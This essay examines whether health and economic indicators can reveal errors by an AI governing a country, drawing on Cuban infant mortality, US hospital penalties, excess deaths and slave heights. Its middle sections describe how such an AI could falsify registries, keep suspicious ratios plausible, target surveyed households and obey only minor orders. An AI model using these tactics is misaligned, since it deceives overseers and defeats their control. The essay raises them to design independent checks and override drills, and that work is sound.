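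Cuba's defenders reply that its record is good even after correction. *The virtues of repression* describes the adjusted indicators as excellent by global standards, and a rate of 9 in 2004 would still be a large improvement on 38.7. These figures don't settle how much credit the government deserves. *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900–1959* finds that Cuba's progress in reducing early death, relative to other Latin American countries, was at least as good before the revolution as after it.

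A distorted indicator can still detect a change. OnCuba News' *Infant mortality, the problem beyond the rate* reports that the official rate rose back to 7.5 in 2022, so however doctors were classifying deaths, the deterioration was still visible. Gonzalez and Gilleskie recommend adding late fetal deaths to infant deaths, which would make the classification matter less because moving a death from one category to the other doesn't change the total.

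### Penalties for readmitting patients

Since October 2012 the US government has cut payments to hospitals when too many elderly patients return within 30 days of going home. The program, which Congress approved in 2010, first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The economist Atul Gupta explains in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* that a single excess readmission could cost a hospital five or six times what it earned from a typical stay. Readmission is a questionable target because some patients who get worse at home need to come back.

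Readmissions fell partly because hospitals were using more observation stays. These are billed as outpatient care and don't count as readmissions, even when the patient lies in an ordinary ward with the same nurses. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) found that the readmission rate for the three conditions, measured the official way, fell by 1.48 percentage points, from 22.14% to 20.65%, but by only 0.66 points when observation stays were counted. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) found that 27% of returns within 30 days in a Milwaukee hospital network were emergency visits or observation stays, which the penalties ignore.

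Most of this probably wasn't cheating, although it looks like it. The readmission rate became less accurate largely because of a billing rule unrelated to readmissions. Several of the same researchers found in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) that observation stays had grown almost as fast for conditions that carried no penalty. They thought a likelier cause was auditors, who were demanding money back for short admissions that they thought hospitals should have billed as outpatient care. The auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013. By comparison, readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022.

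Another clerical change made the fall in readmissions look larger. In 2011 the government let hospitals list 25 diagnoses on a claim instead of 9. Patients then looked sicker in the records, so the risk-adjusted readmission rate fell even if just as many were readmitted.

Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) gives the best evidence of real improvement. He compared hospitals with more and less reason to expect a penalty, and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to how they responded. About half of the fall came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Sabbatini and colleagues found no benefit when they counted observation stays and compared the three penalized conditions with others. But their comparison would miss any improvement in care that hospitals made for all patients.

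Readmitting patients more selectively may have harmed some of them. In *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020) associated the program with 1.2% fewer readmissions from emergency departments even among patients whose symptoms usually call for admission.

The most serious accusation is that the penalties caused deaths. IDSE's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Associated With Higher Mortality* (2018) describes a study by Wadhera and colleagues of 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Among pneumonia patients, the share who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.04 percentage points between the two periods before the program, by 0.26 points after the announcement, and by another 0.44 after the penalties began. Deaths from heart failure were already rising, and then rose faster. The increases came mainly from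 patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. One of the researchers said the program, if responsible, might have caused 10,000 deaths in five years.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) examined monthly data for 2006 to 2014 and found no significant change in the trend of deaths after discharge, either when the government announced the program or when the penalties began. Deaths among heart failure patients had begun rising in 2007, three years before the announcement.

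### Survival at 30 days

These studies disagree partly about when to start counting. The raw death rates that Khera and colleagues report show why this matters.

| | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: died in the hospital | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Pneumonia: died within 30 days of discharge | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Pneumonia: either | about 13.2% | about 13.2% |
| Heart failure: died in the hospital | 4.3% | 3.5% |
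| Heart failure: died within 30 days of discharge | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| Heart failure: either | 12.7% | 13.6% |

Among pneumonia patients, deaths in the hospital fell while deaths after discharge rose, and about as many patients died overall. Hospitals may have been sending home people who would previously have died on the ward. When Wadhera and colleagues instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase associated with the penalties for any of the three conditions, although the announcement of the penalties was still associated with more deaths from heart failure. The penalties therefore probably did not cause a large increase in deaths, but they may have harmed some people with heart failure.

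Survival statistics also depend on when counting stops. Suppose that of 1,000 surgical patients, 30 die in the first 30 days and another 30 in the next 60. If intensive care delays half of the early deaths by a month, survival at 30 days rises from 97% to 98.5%, but survival at 90 days is still 94%. An extra month of life may be worth having, but a hospital paid according to its 30-day figures would also gain from keeping patients alive past day 30 when they wanted treatment to stop.

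There is some evidence that hospitals pay attention to such dates. Wright and colleagues cite a study of hospitals that had escaped the readmission penalties. These hospitals used observation stays more often for heart failure patients who returned just before the 30-day limit than for those who returned just after it. Deaths at 30 days also affect hospitals' income directly under a separate US program, which penalized 1,360 hospitals and rewarded 1,700 in 2015, according to The Incidental Economist's *Pay for performance worked this time, right?*

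Checking survival at a later date can show whether a policy saved lives or only postponed deaths. Gupta estimated that the readmission penalties reduced the death rate among heart attack patients by about 0.45 percentage points at 30 days and 1.3 points at one year. If hospitals had only kept patients alive past the thirtieth day, the one-year rate would not have improved. The 30-day estimate is borderline statistically significant, but the two estimates together suggest that the penalties saved some lives.

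### Excess deaths

In all these cases, researchers found the distortion by counting more than the target covered. The broadest count of deaths includes all causes, so changing the cause on a death certificate doesn't affect it. Excess mortality is that count minus the number of deaths that would normally have occurred.

Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated the normal number by fitting a trend to the years 2015 to 2019:

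expected deaths in week t of year Y = αₜ + βY

Here αₜ adjusts for the season, since more people die in winter, and β is the yearly trend. The excess is actual deaths minus expected deaths, summed over the weeks.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of excess deaths. Suppose annual deaths in the invented country rose steadily from 76,000 to 80,000 over five years, and 90,000 people died in the sixth. Continuing the trend gives a baseline of 81,000 and an excess of 9,000. Using the five-year average of 78,000 instead gives an excess of 12,000.

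The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. Karlinsky and Kobak found that many countries had reported these deaths accurately, but that Russia, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan had substantially undercounted them. In 2021 Peru reviewed its records and raised its official toll from about 69,000 to 180,000.

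Deceit explains only part of the gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths. Many people died without a test, and others died because hospitals were too full to treat their heart attacks. Lockdowns also prevented some deaths from influenza, which lowers the excess. The method's main weakness as a check on a governing AI is that it needs an honest count of all deaths. It exposed Russia's undercount because the country's statistical agency kept publishing the totals. Where nobody had kept complete records, the World Health Organization had to estimate deaths with models, and governments could dispute the results more easily.

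### Checking economic growth from space

Economic activity can't be counted directly the way deaths can, but it produces light at night, which satellites can measure without a government's cooperation. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) used this light to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth.

The logic is simple. Suppose true growth is β times the growth in night-time light, and that autocracies inflate their growth by a fraction σ. Then

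reported growth in democracies = β × growth in light

reported growth in autocracies = (1 + σ) × β × growth in light

Dividing the second relationship by the first gives 1 + σ. For example, if a 10% increase in light goes with 3% reported growth in democracies and 4% in autocracies, σ is about 33%. Martínez concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%.

Martínez tested many economic differences between autocracies and democracies and found that they did not explain why the same reported growth comes with less light in autocracies. The exaggeration was also larger where governments had more to gain from it or faced weaker constraints, which differences in street lighting can't easily explain. But the method estimates an average across many countries and years. It can't show that a particular government lied about a particular year, since light also changes when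 a city replaces its lamps.

### When an AI runs the registry

The hospitals and governments in these cases distorted figures without having to change what people wanted. Preference shaping can't undo a death, but a clerk can still leave it out of the register. Preference shaping can change how people answer an opinion survey, even if the survey is conducted honestly.

| Indicator | Could preference shaping move it? | Could the governing AI falsify it? |
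|---|---|---|
| Approval in the AI's own poll | Yes | Easily |
| Self-rated health in an independent survey | Yes | With difficulty |
| Deaths in a registry the AI runs | Slightly, through behavior | Easily |
| Deaths that independent staff count | Slightly, through behavior | With difficulty |
| Night-time light seen by a foreign satellite | Slightly, through behavior | Only by changing the lights |

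A governing AI that ran the clinics and registries could falsify statistics more easily than people can. Human institutions need many people to cooperate in a falsification, and some of them talk, as the heart surgeons did when surveyed. The Cuban figures looked suspicious because one kind of death was out of proportion to another. An AI that produced both numbers could keep the ratio at a plausible 1.8. It could also leave the lights on in empty districts, though that would cost more than editing a database.

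A well-meaning AI might have less reason to falsify figures than a Cuban doctor with a target to meet, at least until overseers start correcting it whenever the figures get worse. But it could still make an indicator misleading by accident, as American auditors did with readmission rates when they tried to save money on short hospital stays. An AI that ran every ministry would make thousands of rules a year, and any of them might change what counts as a hospital stay, a job or a crime. Overseers should therefore require figures under both the old and new definitions for several years, so that they can see how much of any change comes from the new definition.

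### What independent collection would require

The people who collect the data would need to see the events they record for themselves, because an office that gets its figures from the AI's hospitals isn't really independent. Its staff would have to be able to visit households, clinics and cemeteries without warning, keep records on equipment the AI doesn't control, and be paid from a source it can't cut off. Foreign analysts should hold copies of the records, so that nobody could quietly revise old figures to make new ones look better.

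They would not have to count everything. Statisticians can estimate how many deaths a registry has missed by comparing it with a second, independent list:

total deaths ≈ (deaths in registry × deaths in survey) / deaths in both

Suppose the AI's registry in the invented country shows 80,000 deaths in a year. Surveyors visit households containing about 110,000 people and learn of 1,000 deaths in the same year. If only 889 of those deaths appear in the registry, the true total is about 90,000, give or take 2,000. The survey would reveal the whole increase described at the start, even though the registry showed none of it.

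The formula assumes that a death missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. Deaths of people who live alone may not fit this assumption, because no relative can report them to either the registrar or the surveyor. The estimate would then be too low. The AI also must not know in advance which households the surveyors will visit, or it could register the deaths in those households correctly and omit others.

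Collectors who used the AI to plan their routes, translate their interviews or clean their data would give it this information and a chance to alter the results. Avoiding that would be expensive for a country that had handed most of its office work to the AI, because the country would have to keep training people to do some of this work without it, even though they would be slower.

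## Errors that leave health and wealth intact

Even accurate welfare figures can't reveal an error that doesn't change them. A governing AI could keep people healthy, rich and safe from crime for a century, with independent staff counting every death, and still be making a terrible mistake that doesn't show up in hospital or tax records. A critic of the check could add that this is the most likely kind of mistake, since a capable and well-meaning AI probably wouldn't let people starve.

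### A utopia with hidden flaws

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a very good future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or artificial beings. Health and income statistics in this world would be excellent.

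Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a world like this could still miss most of the value it might have had. Three of their possible flaws are especially hard to measure:

- *Digital beings*. If some future AI systems have interests of their own and greatly outnumber humans, how people treat them could matter more than anything else. Their owners might use them like any other software, and even if they didn't suffer, their lives might be far worse than they could have been. The opposite mistake is possible too. If digital beings could vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if there is something especially valuable about human values.
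- *Population size*. On one view, the best population is the one with the greatest total well-being, so a small society of very happy people wastes most of its opportunity. On a rival view, a life adds value only if it is better than some positive minimum, and creating huge numbers of barely happy people makes things worse.
- *A wrong theory of well-being*. A society might fill the future with beings in constant bliss who know nothing, achieve nothing and have no friends. Hedonists could approve of this, but objective-list theorists would think it nearly worthless. If hedonism is right, a society devoted to achievement and friendship could be the wasteful one.

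The inhabitants might not mind any of this. Hardly anyone today minds that the population isn't larger, even those who would be glad to live in a bigger society. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with mediocre conditions. Nobody would then complain, and the objective indicators would not show a problem either.

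Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments. These practices came from moral beliefs more than from a lack of resources, and becoming richer does not automatically correct a moral belief. They then list six present-day outlooks, from religious conservatism to socialism, each of which implies that something in the modern world is catastrophic. Of these catastrophes, only the deaths of millions of children each year from easily preventable diseases would stand out in a death registry.

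These outlooks contradict one another, so the list is better evidence of disagreement than of six hidden catastrophes. But if even one of the other five is right, the check is missing something enormous.

### One bad factor

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1:

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

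They give an example with six factors scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, which sounds like a good future, but the product is 0.021.

In the model, a check's usefulness depends heavily on which factor is failing. If health is the factor at 0.03, and the check leads people to raise it to 0.9, the product rises thirtyfold to 0.64. If the factor at 0.03 is one the check can't detect, raising the other five to 1 brings the product only to 0.03.

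Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider factors that vary at random. Five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, have an average score of 0.5, but their expected product is only 1/32, or about 0.03. The product is below 0.034 in three-quarters of these futures and above 0.48 in only one in a thousand.

The pessimistic result depends on several assumptions. The first is that the factors multiply, and some goods do seem to depend on each other in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who has severe depression but whose life is otherwise going well, and suggest that her well-being may be closer to that of a typical person than to the best lives. That loss is large, but much smaller than the 98% loss in the six-factor example. If value were partly a sum, a single failure would do less damage.

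A second assumption is that the five factors are independent. If their scores were always equal, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high, even though no factor had improved on average. Independence also matters for the check. Good health figures are some evidence that the rest is going well if an AI that neglects health tends to neglect other things, but they are no evidence if the factors are independent.

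This arithmetic could even be an argument for a governing AI, because a single ruler who gets either everything right or everything wrong may be a better bet than many decision-makers who each get something wrong. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing, but he warns that centralized power has a terrible record and the idea needs much more investigation before anyone acts on it.

The number of factors also matters. In the discussion below *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, one reader objected that if value is that fragile, fixing one factor gains little because many others will still be wrong. The reply was that this is true with 100 factors but perhaps not with 5.

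The assumption that contributes most to making the best futures rare is that value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people put to good use, as some moral views hold. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach in principle, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Other views cap value at a level that a much smaller society could approach. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view of the first kind and 0.8 on two of the second. They argue that most plausible views are demanding in some way. But they admit that their conclusion conflicts with intuition, since most of us would prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

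The objection to the check requires only that something very important can go wrong while people remain healthy and prosperous. It doesn't depend on examples involving galaxies, or even on multiplication. A more familiar example is people losing control of their own society.

### Good services and no real say

Most people have some influence over their government even between elections, because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this influence without any AI seizing power. As machines do more of the work, governments would depend less on their citizens, like some oil-rich states today, and would have less reason to listen to them.

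They think such a state might look efficient and even benevolent. Crime and petty corruption could fall while tax revenue rose and public services improved. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. Citizens would find it hard to criticize decisions they couldn't understand, and the state could predict a protest and stop it before it began. The economy could grow quickly by the usual measures while people directed less and less of it.

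Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative disempowerment from an absolute kind, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. For example, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy until food became unaffordable. Body measures would show this. But relative disempowerment could come first, so by the time deaths rose, the people reading the figures might no longer have the power to respond.

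How could anyone notice sooner? Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for measuring how well they serve people. They still propose that researchers track:

- *in the economy*, AI's share of national income, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision;
- *in culture*, how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from humans, and how common and how deep relationships with AI have become;
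- *in politics*, how complicated laws are, how far AI is involved in courts, policy and security, and whether ordinary democratic methods still change outcomes.

Most of these signs would work better in today's countries than in one that had chosen to be governed by AI. AI's share of major decisions there would be close to 100% from the first day, so it couldn't rise enough to show that matters were getting worse. Complicated laws are also an ambiguous sign, because a fair tax system may need more pages than a crude one.

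The last political measure is the most useful, but preference shaping could make a simple version of it misleading. An overseer might count how often policy changed after most citizens opposed it. If the AI has persuaded citizens to agree with it, they will rarely oppose anything, and the few small changes they do want will probably go through. The paper's definition of alignment has the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues define a well-aligned system as one that satisfies what people want, so an AI could become better aligned by changing those wants.

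Overseers could instead test directly whether people can still overrule the AI and govern without it. Every year, a panel of citizens chosen by lot would order a real change that the AI had advised against, such as moving a clinic, and independent staff would check whether it happened and whether it lasted. Occasionally, human officials would run a whole district for a month without the AI. The results wouldn't depend on how satisfied people felt. An AI could still obey minor orders and resist important ones, so the tests would need to include some orders it had strong reasons to oppose.

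### What height can and can't show about slavery

Economists have spent decades studying the food and growth of enslaved Americans, and their research can test what body measures miss. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slaves received enough food for the work their owners demanded. Other scholars disputed this. Schneider (2017) reports in *Children's growth in an adaptive framework* that Richard Sutch agreed the diet supplied enough energy but thought it lacked variety and important nutrients, while Kenneth and Virginia Kiple found too little iron and calcium. A later study of South Carolina, Georgia and Florida gave more support to Fogel and Engerman.

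That debate was mostly about working adults. In *A Peculiar Population*, Steckel (1986) showed that children suffered the worst harm. He used the manifests of ships that carried enslaved people along the American coast, which recorded each person's height. By Schneider's recalculation, boys aged five and a half were on average 3.23 standard deviations below modern height standards, and girls 2.89. Fewer than one in a thousand healthy modern boys are that short. Survivors made up most of this deficit by adulthood, when the gap was 0.81 standard deviations for men and 0.67 for women. The average enslaved man was therefore taller than about a fifth of men by modern standards.

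Steckel attributed the children's short stature and later recovery in height to owners feeding enslaved people according to the work they did. Young children ate mostly cheap grain, and meat came when they started working in the fields at about ten. He estimated that feeding children enough meat would have earned their owners a return of about −1.7% a year, or up to 4.5% on more favorable assumptions, compared with an average return of about 10% on the price of a slave. Philip Coelho and Robert McGuire attributed 31% of the children's shortfall in height to hookworm, a parasite that was common around the slave quarters. Steckel replied that death rates were steady from the age of seven, so a decline in disease could not explain the recovery in height.

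Schneider adds that the first years of life were especially bad. Mothers typically had a month off after giving birth, and on large plantations they could then return to feed their babies only two or three times during the working day. Many owners gave no rations for children under two.

Body measures can therefore reveal a catastrophe that was hard to see in the adults. They also helped correct the death records. Steckel's *A Dreadful Childhood* (1986) reports that early work from plantation records put infant mortality at 152.6 per 1,000 births, and that a later estimate from census data raised it to 182.7. In *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children*, Steckel (1985) used the heights of small children to estimate that newborns weighed only about 5.1 pounds, and inferred that even more babies had died than scholars thought. Schneider doubts the birth weight, because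 populations with babies that small have very short adults. He thinks the babies were bigger at birth and became stunted afterwards.

Adult height gives a very different impression of slavery.

| Women | Average height |
|---|---|
| Enslaved in the United States | 158.9 cm |
| Prisoners in the Netherlands | 156.7 cm |
| Convicts from rural England | 156.6 cm |
| Convicts from rural Ireland | 155.7 cm |
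| Convicts from urban Ireland | 155.3 cm |
| Convicts from urban England | 154.3 cm |

The Europeans had grown up free but poor. Someone who ranked these women by height would conclude that slavery was the best of the six conditions. Death rates would not have corrected this impression for young adults, since Schneider reports that the differences between slaves and other Americans had largely disappeared by the ages of 20 to 24. (Prisoners may have been shorter than other working women, and the people whom owners shipped along the coast may not have been typical slaves.)

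The enslaved children's heights were a warning sign partly because pork was expensive. If meat had been cheap enough for feeding children well to earn more than 10%, profit-seeking owners would have had a reason to do it. Far fewer children would have been stunted, but slavery would have been just as wrong. A person's height doesn't show whether an owner can whip her or sell her children. The purpose of the ship manifests does show that people were treating other people as property, but the measurements in them add nothing to that evidence.

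A longer list of indicators would have revealed what height did not. Nussbaum's list includes safety from assault, freedom to move around, education, property and a political voice, and slavery denied all of them. Some of these improved after emancipation. In a 2017 talk, also called *A Dreadful Childhood*, Steckel noted that literacy jumped among Black Americans born just after the Civil War, and that the wealth of Black southerners grew sharply from the 1890s.

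American slavery is not a good example of contentment hiding an injustice, though, because many enslaved Americans resisted or ran away. It does not fit Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that past wrongs were often not obvious even to their victims. Enslaved people's objections had no effect because they had no vote and white voters did not give their interests equal weight. A list of indicators can fail in the same way if it leaves some people out. The officials of a slave state could have adopted every item on Nussbaum's list and reported excellent results for citizens alone.

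### What was attainable

Suppose life expectancy rises from 80 to 100 over an AI's first 40 years. That would be a huge success by any past standard, and approval would deservedly be high. But if people could have lived to 130 with different research priorities, they have received only 40% of the possible gain:

(100 − 80) / (130 − 80) = 0.4

No record contains the 130. The AI might have slightly undervalued long life or been too cautious about new treatments, and every year's figures would still have been the best in history. MacAskill argues more generally that a future could be wonderful compared with today and still fall far short of what was possible.

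The lost years would mean many more deaths. In a population of 10 million with a stable size and age mix, the number of deaths each year is about 10 million divided by life expectancy. That is 125,000 at a life expectancy of 80, 100,000 at 100 and about 77,000 at 130. If life expectancy rose from 80 to 100 when better choices would have raised it to 130, the registry would correctly show 25,000 fewer deaths a year, but not the further 23,000 that could have been avoided.

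Sen found hidden deprivation by comparing Bihar with Kerala and China with Africa. If one AI governs everywhere, or has medical technology that nobody else has, there may be no better-off population to compare with the one it governs.

Experts could try to estimate what was attainable, but small differences in their estimates would change the verdict. The AI achieved 80% of the possible gain if the true limit was 105, but 25% if it was 160. The AI might also be the only expert capable of making the estimate, and the error that slowed its research could then also lower its estimate of what research could have achieved.

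Comparing districts gives a partial answer. If the longest-lived tenth of districts reach 108, and this isn't due to chance or to healthy people moving there, at least 108 was attainable with existing technology. This method can detect existing treatments that don't reach everyone, but not treatments that nobody looked for, which is one reason to pay for some medical research that the AI doesn't direct.

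Some people will feel that a missed opportunity isn't a moral failure the way a famine is. A government that gives everyone a hundred good years has not obviously wronged them, and Nussbaum's approach, which requires only that everyone reach a decent threshold, might give no grounds for criticism. This view is reasonable if nobody could have known about the missing treatment, but much less so if the AI knew of a promising line of research and dropped it because people had stopped asking for longer lives.

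### Which errors could a check catch?

| Error | Death and health records | A longer list that includes freedom and political power |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money for emergency wards | Yes | Yes |
| Poor food for one group's children | Yes, with separate figures for the group | Yes, with separate figures for the group |
| Bondage of well-fed adults | No | Yes, if the list covers them |
| Gradual loss of political influence | Only if people later go without necessities | Perhaps, with regular drills |
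| Medical progress far slower than it could be | No | No, without an estimate of what was possible |
| A wrong theory of well-being | Only if it damages health | Sometimes |
| Cruelty to animals or digital beings | No | No |
| Too few or too many people | No | No |

People disagree about whether and how to include autonomy in the list of indicators, but without it the check can't detect bondage or the loss of political influence. Those two errors are the best argument for a longer list, even though the additional items are harder to measure than deaths.

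No measure of how living humans are doing can detect the errors in the last two rows. Cruelty to animals leaves plenty of evidence, so measuring it only requires someone to decide that animals count. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and inspectors could record their injuries and living space as objectively as a registrar records human deaths. Digital beings are harder to assess because researchers would also need to know which of them have experiences at all, and what a good life would be for them.

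A census can show exactly how many people there are, but whether another billion happy people would make the world better is a philosophical question. More data on the people who already exist won't answer it.

A wrong theory of well-being is an intermediate case. Suppose the AI comes to believe that only pleasant feelings matter, and encourages people to spend their days in blissful solitude. Surveys of friendship, learning and work would show a collapse, so a list that included those goods would raise an alarm. A hedonist could reply that the alarm is false because the people are happier than ever. The list can be used to detect that the AI is acting on a different theory of well-being from the one the list is based on, but not to decide which theory is right.

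### What a partial check is worth

Defenders of the check can argue that health records are worth monitoring even though they miss some kinds of error. Famine, epidemics, poisoned water and neglected hospitals have killed enormous numbers of people, and a society that reliably noticed them early would have avoided many of the worst disasters in history.

The product model partly supports this reply. If a check keeps two of the five random factors from falling below 0.5, those two average 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the expected value of the future rises from about 0.03 to 0.75² × 0.5³, or about 0.07. More than doubling the expected value is worth a great deal of effort, even though the result is still far below the 0.48 that the best of these futures achieve.

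Good figures should make people more confident in the AI, though by less than they might think. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it has a serious error that affects health and, independently, a 30% chance that it has one that doesn't. If the check catches 90% of errors that affect health and gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of an error that affects health from 30% to about 4%. The chance of the other kind is still 30%, so the chance of at least one serious error falls only from 51% to about 33%.

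People might wrongly treat a clean result as a reason to give the AI more power. After 30 years of falling death rates, letting it write the constitution or decide the rights of digital beings might seem like the natural next step. The figures would be good evidence that the AI can run hospitals, but almost no evidence that it is right about constitutions or the rights of digital beings. The AI might also have been keeping health just above the level that would trigger an alarm, as in the earlier example.

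No indicator will settle the deeper moral questions, so overseers need another safeguard against getting them wrong. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for a society that can guide itself towards a good future, where people with many different moral views can flourish and the main options remain open. For a governing AI, that suggests limited terms of office and a ban on decisions that later generations couldn't reverse.

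Measures of bodily health also help with moral errors, because people who are alive, well fed and able to think clearly have a chance of discovering a moral mistake their grandparents missed, as opponents of slavery did. But they can correct it only if they still have power over the AI, so the drills that test that power deserve as much attention as the death rate.
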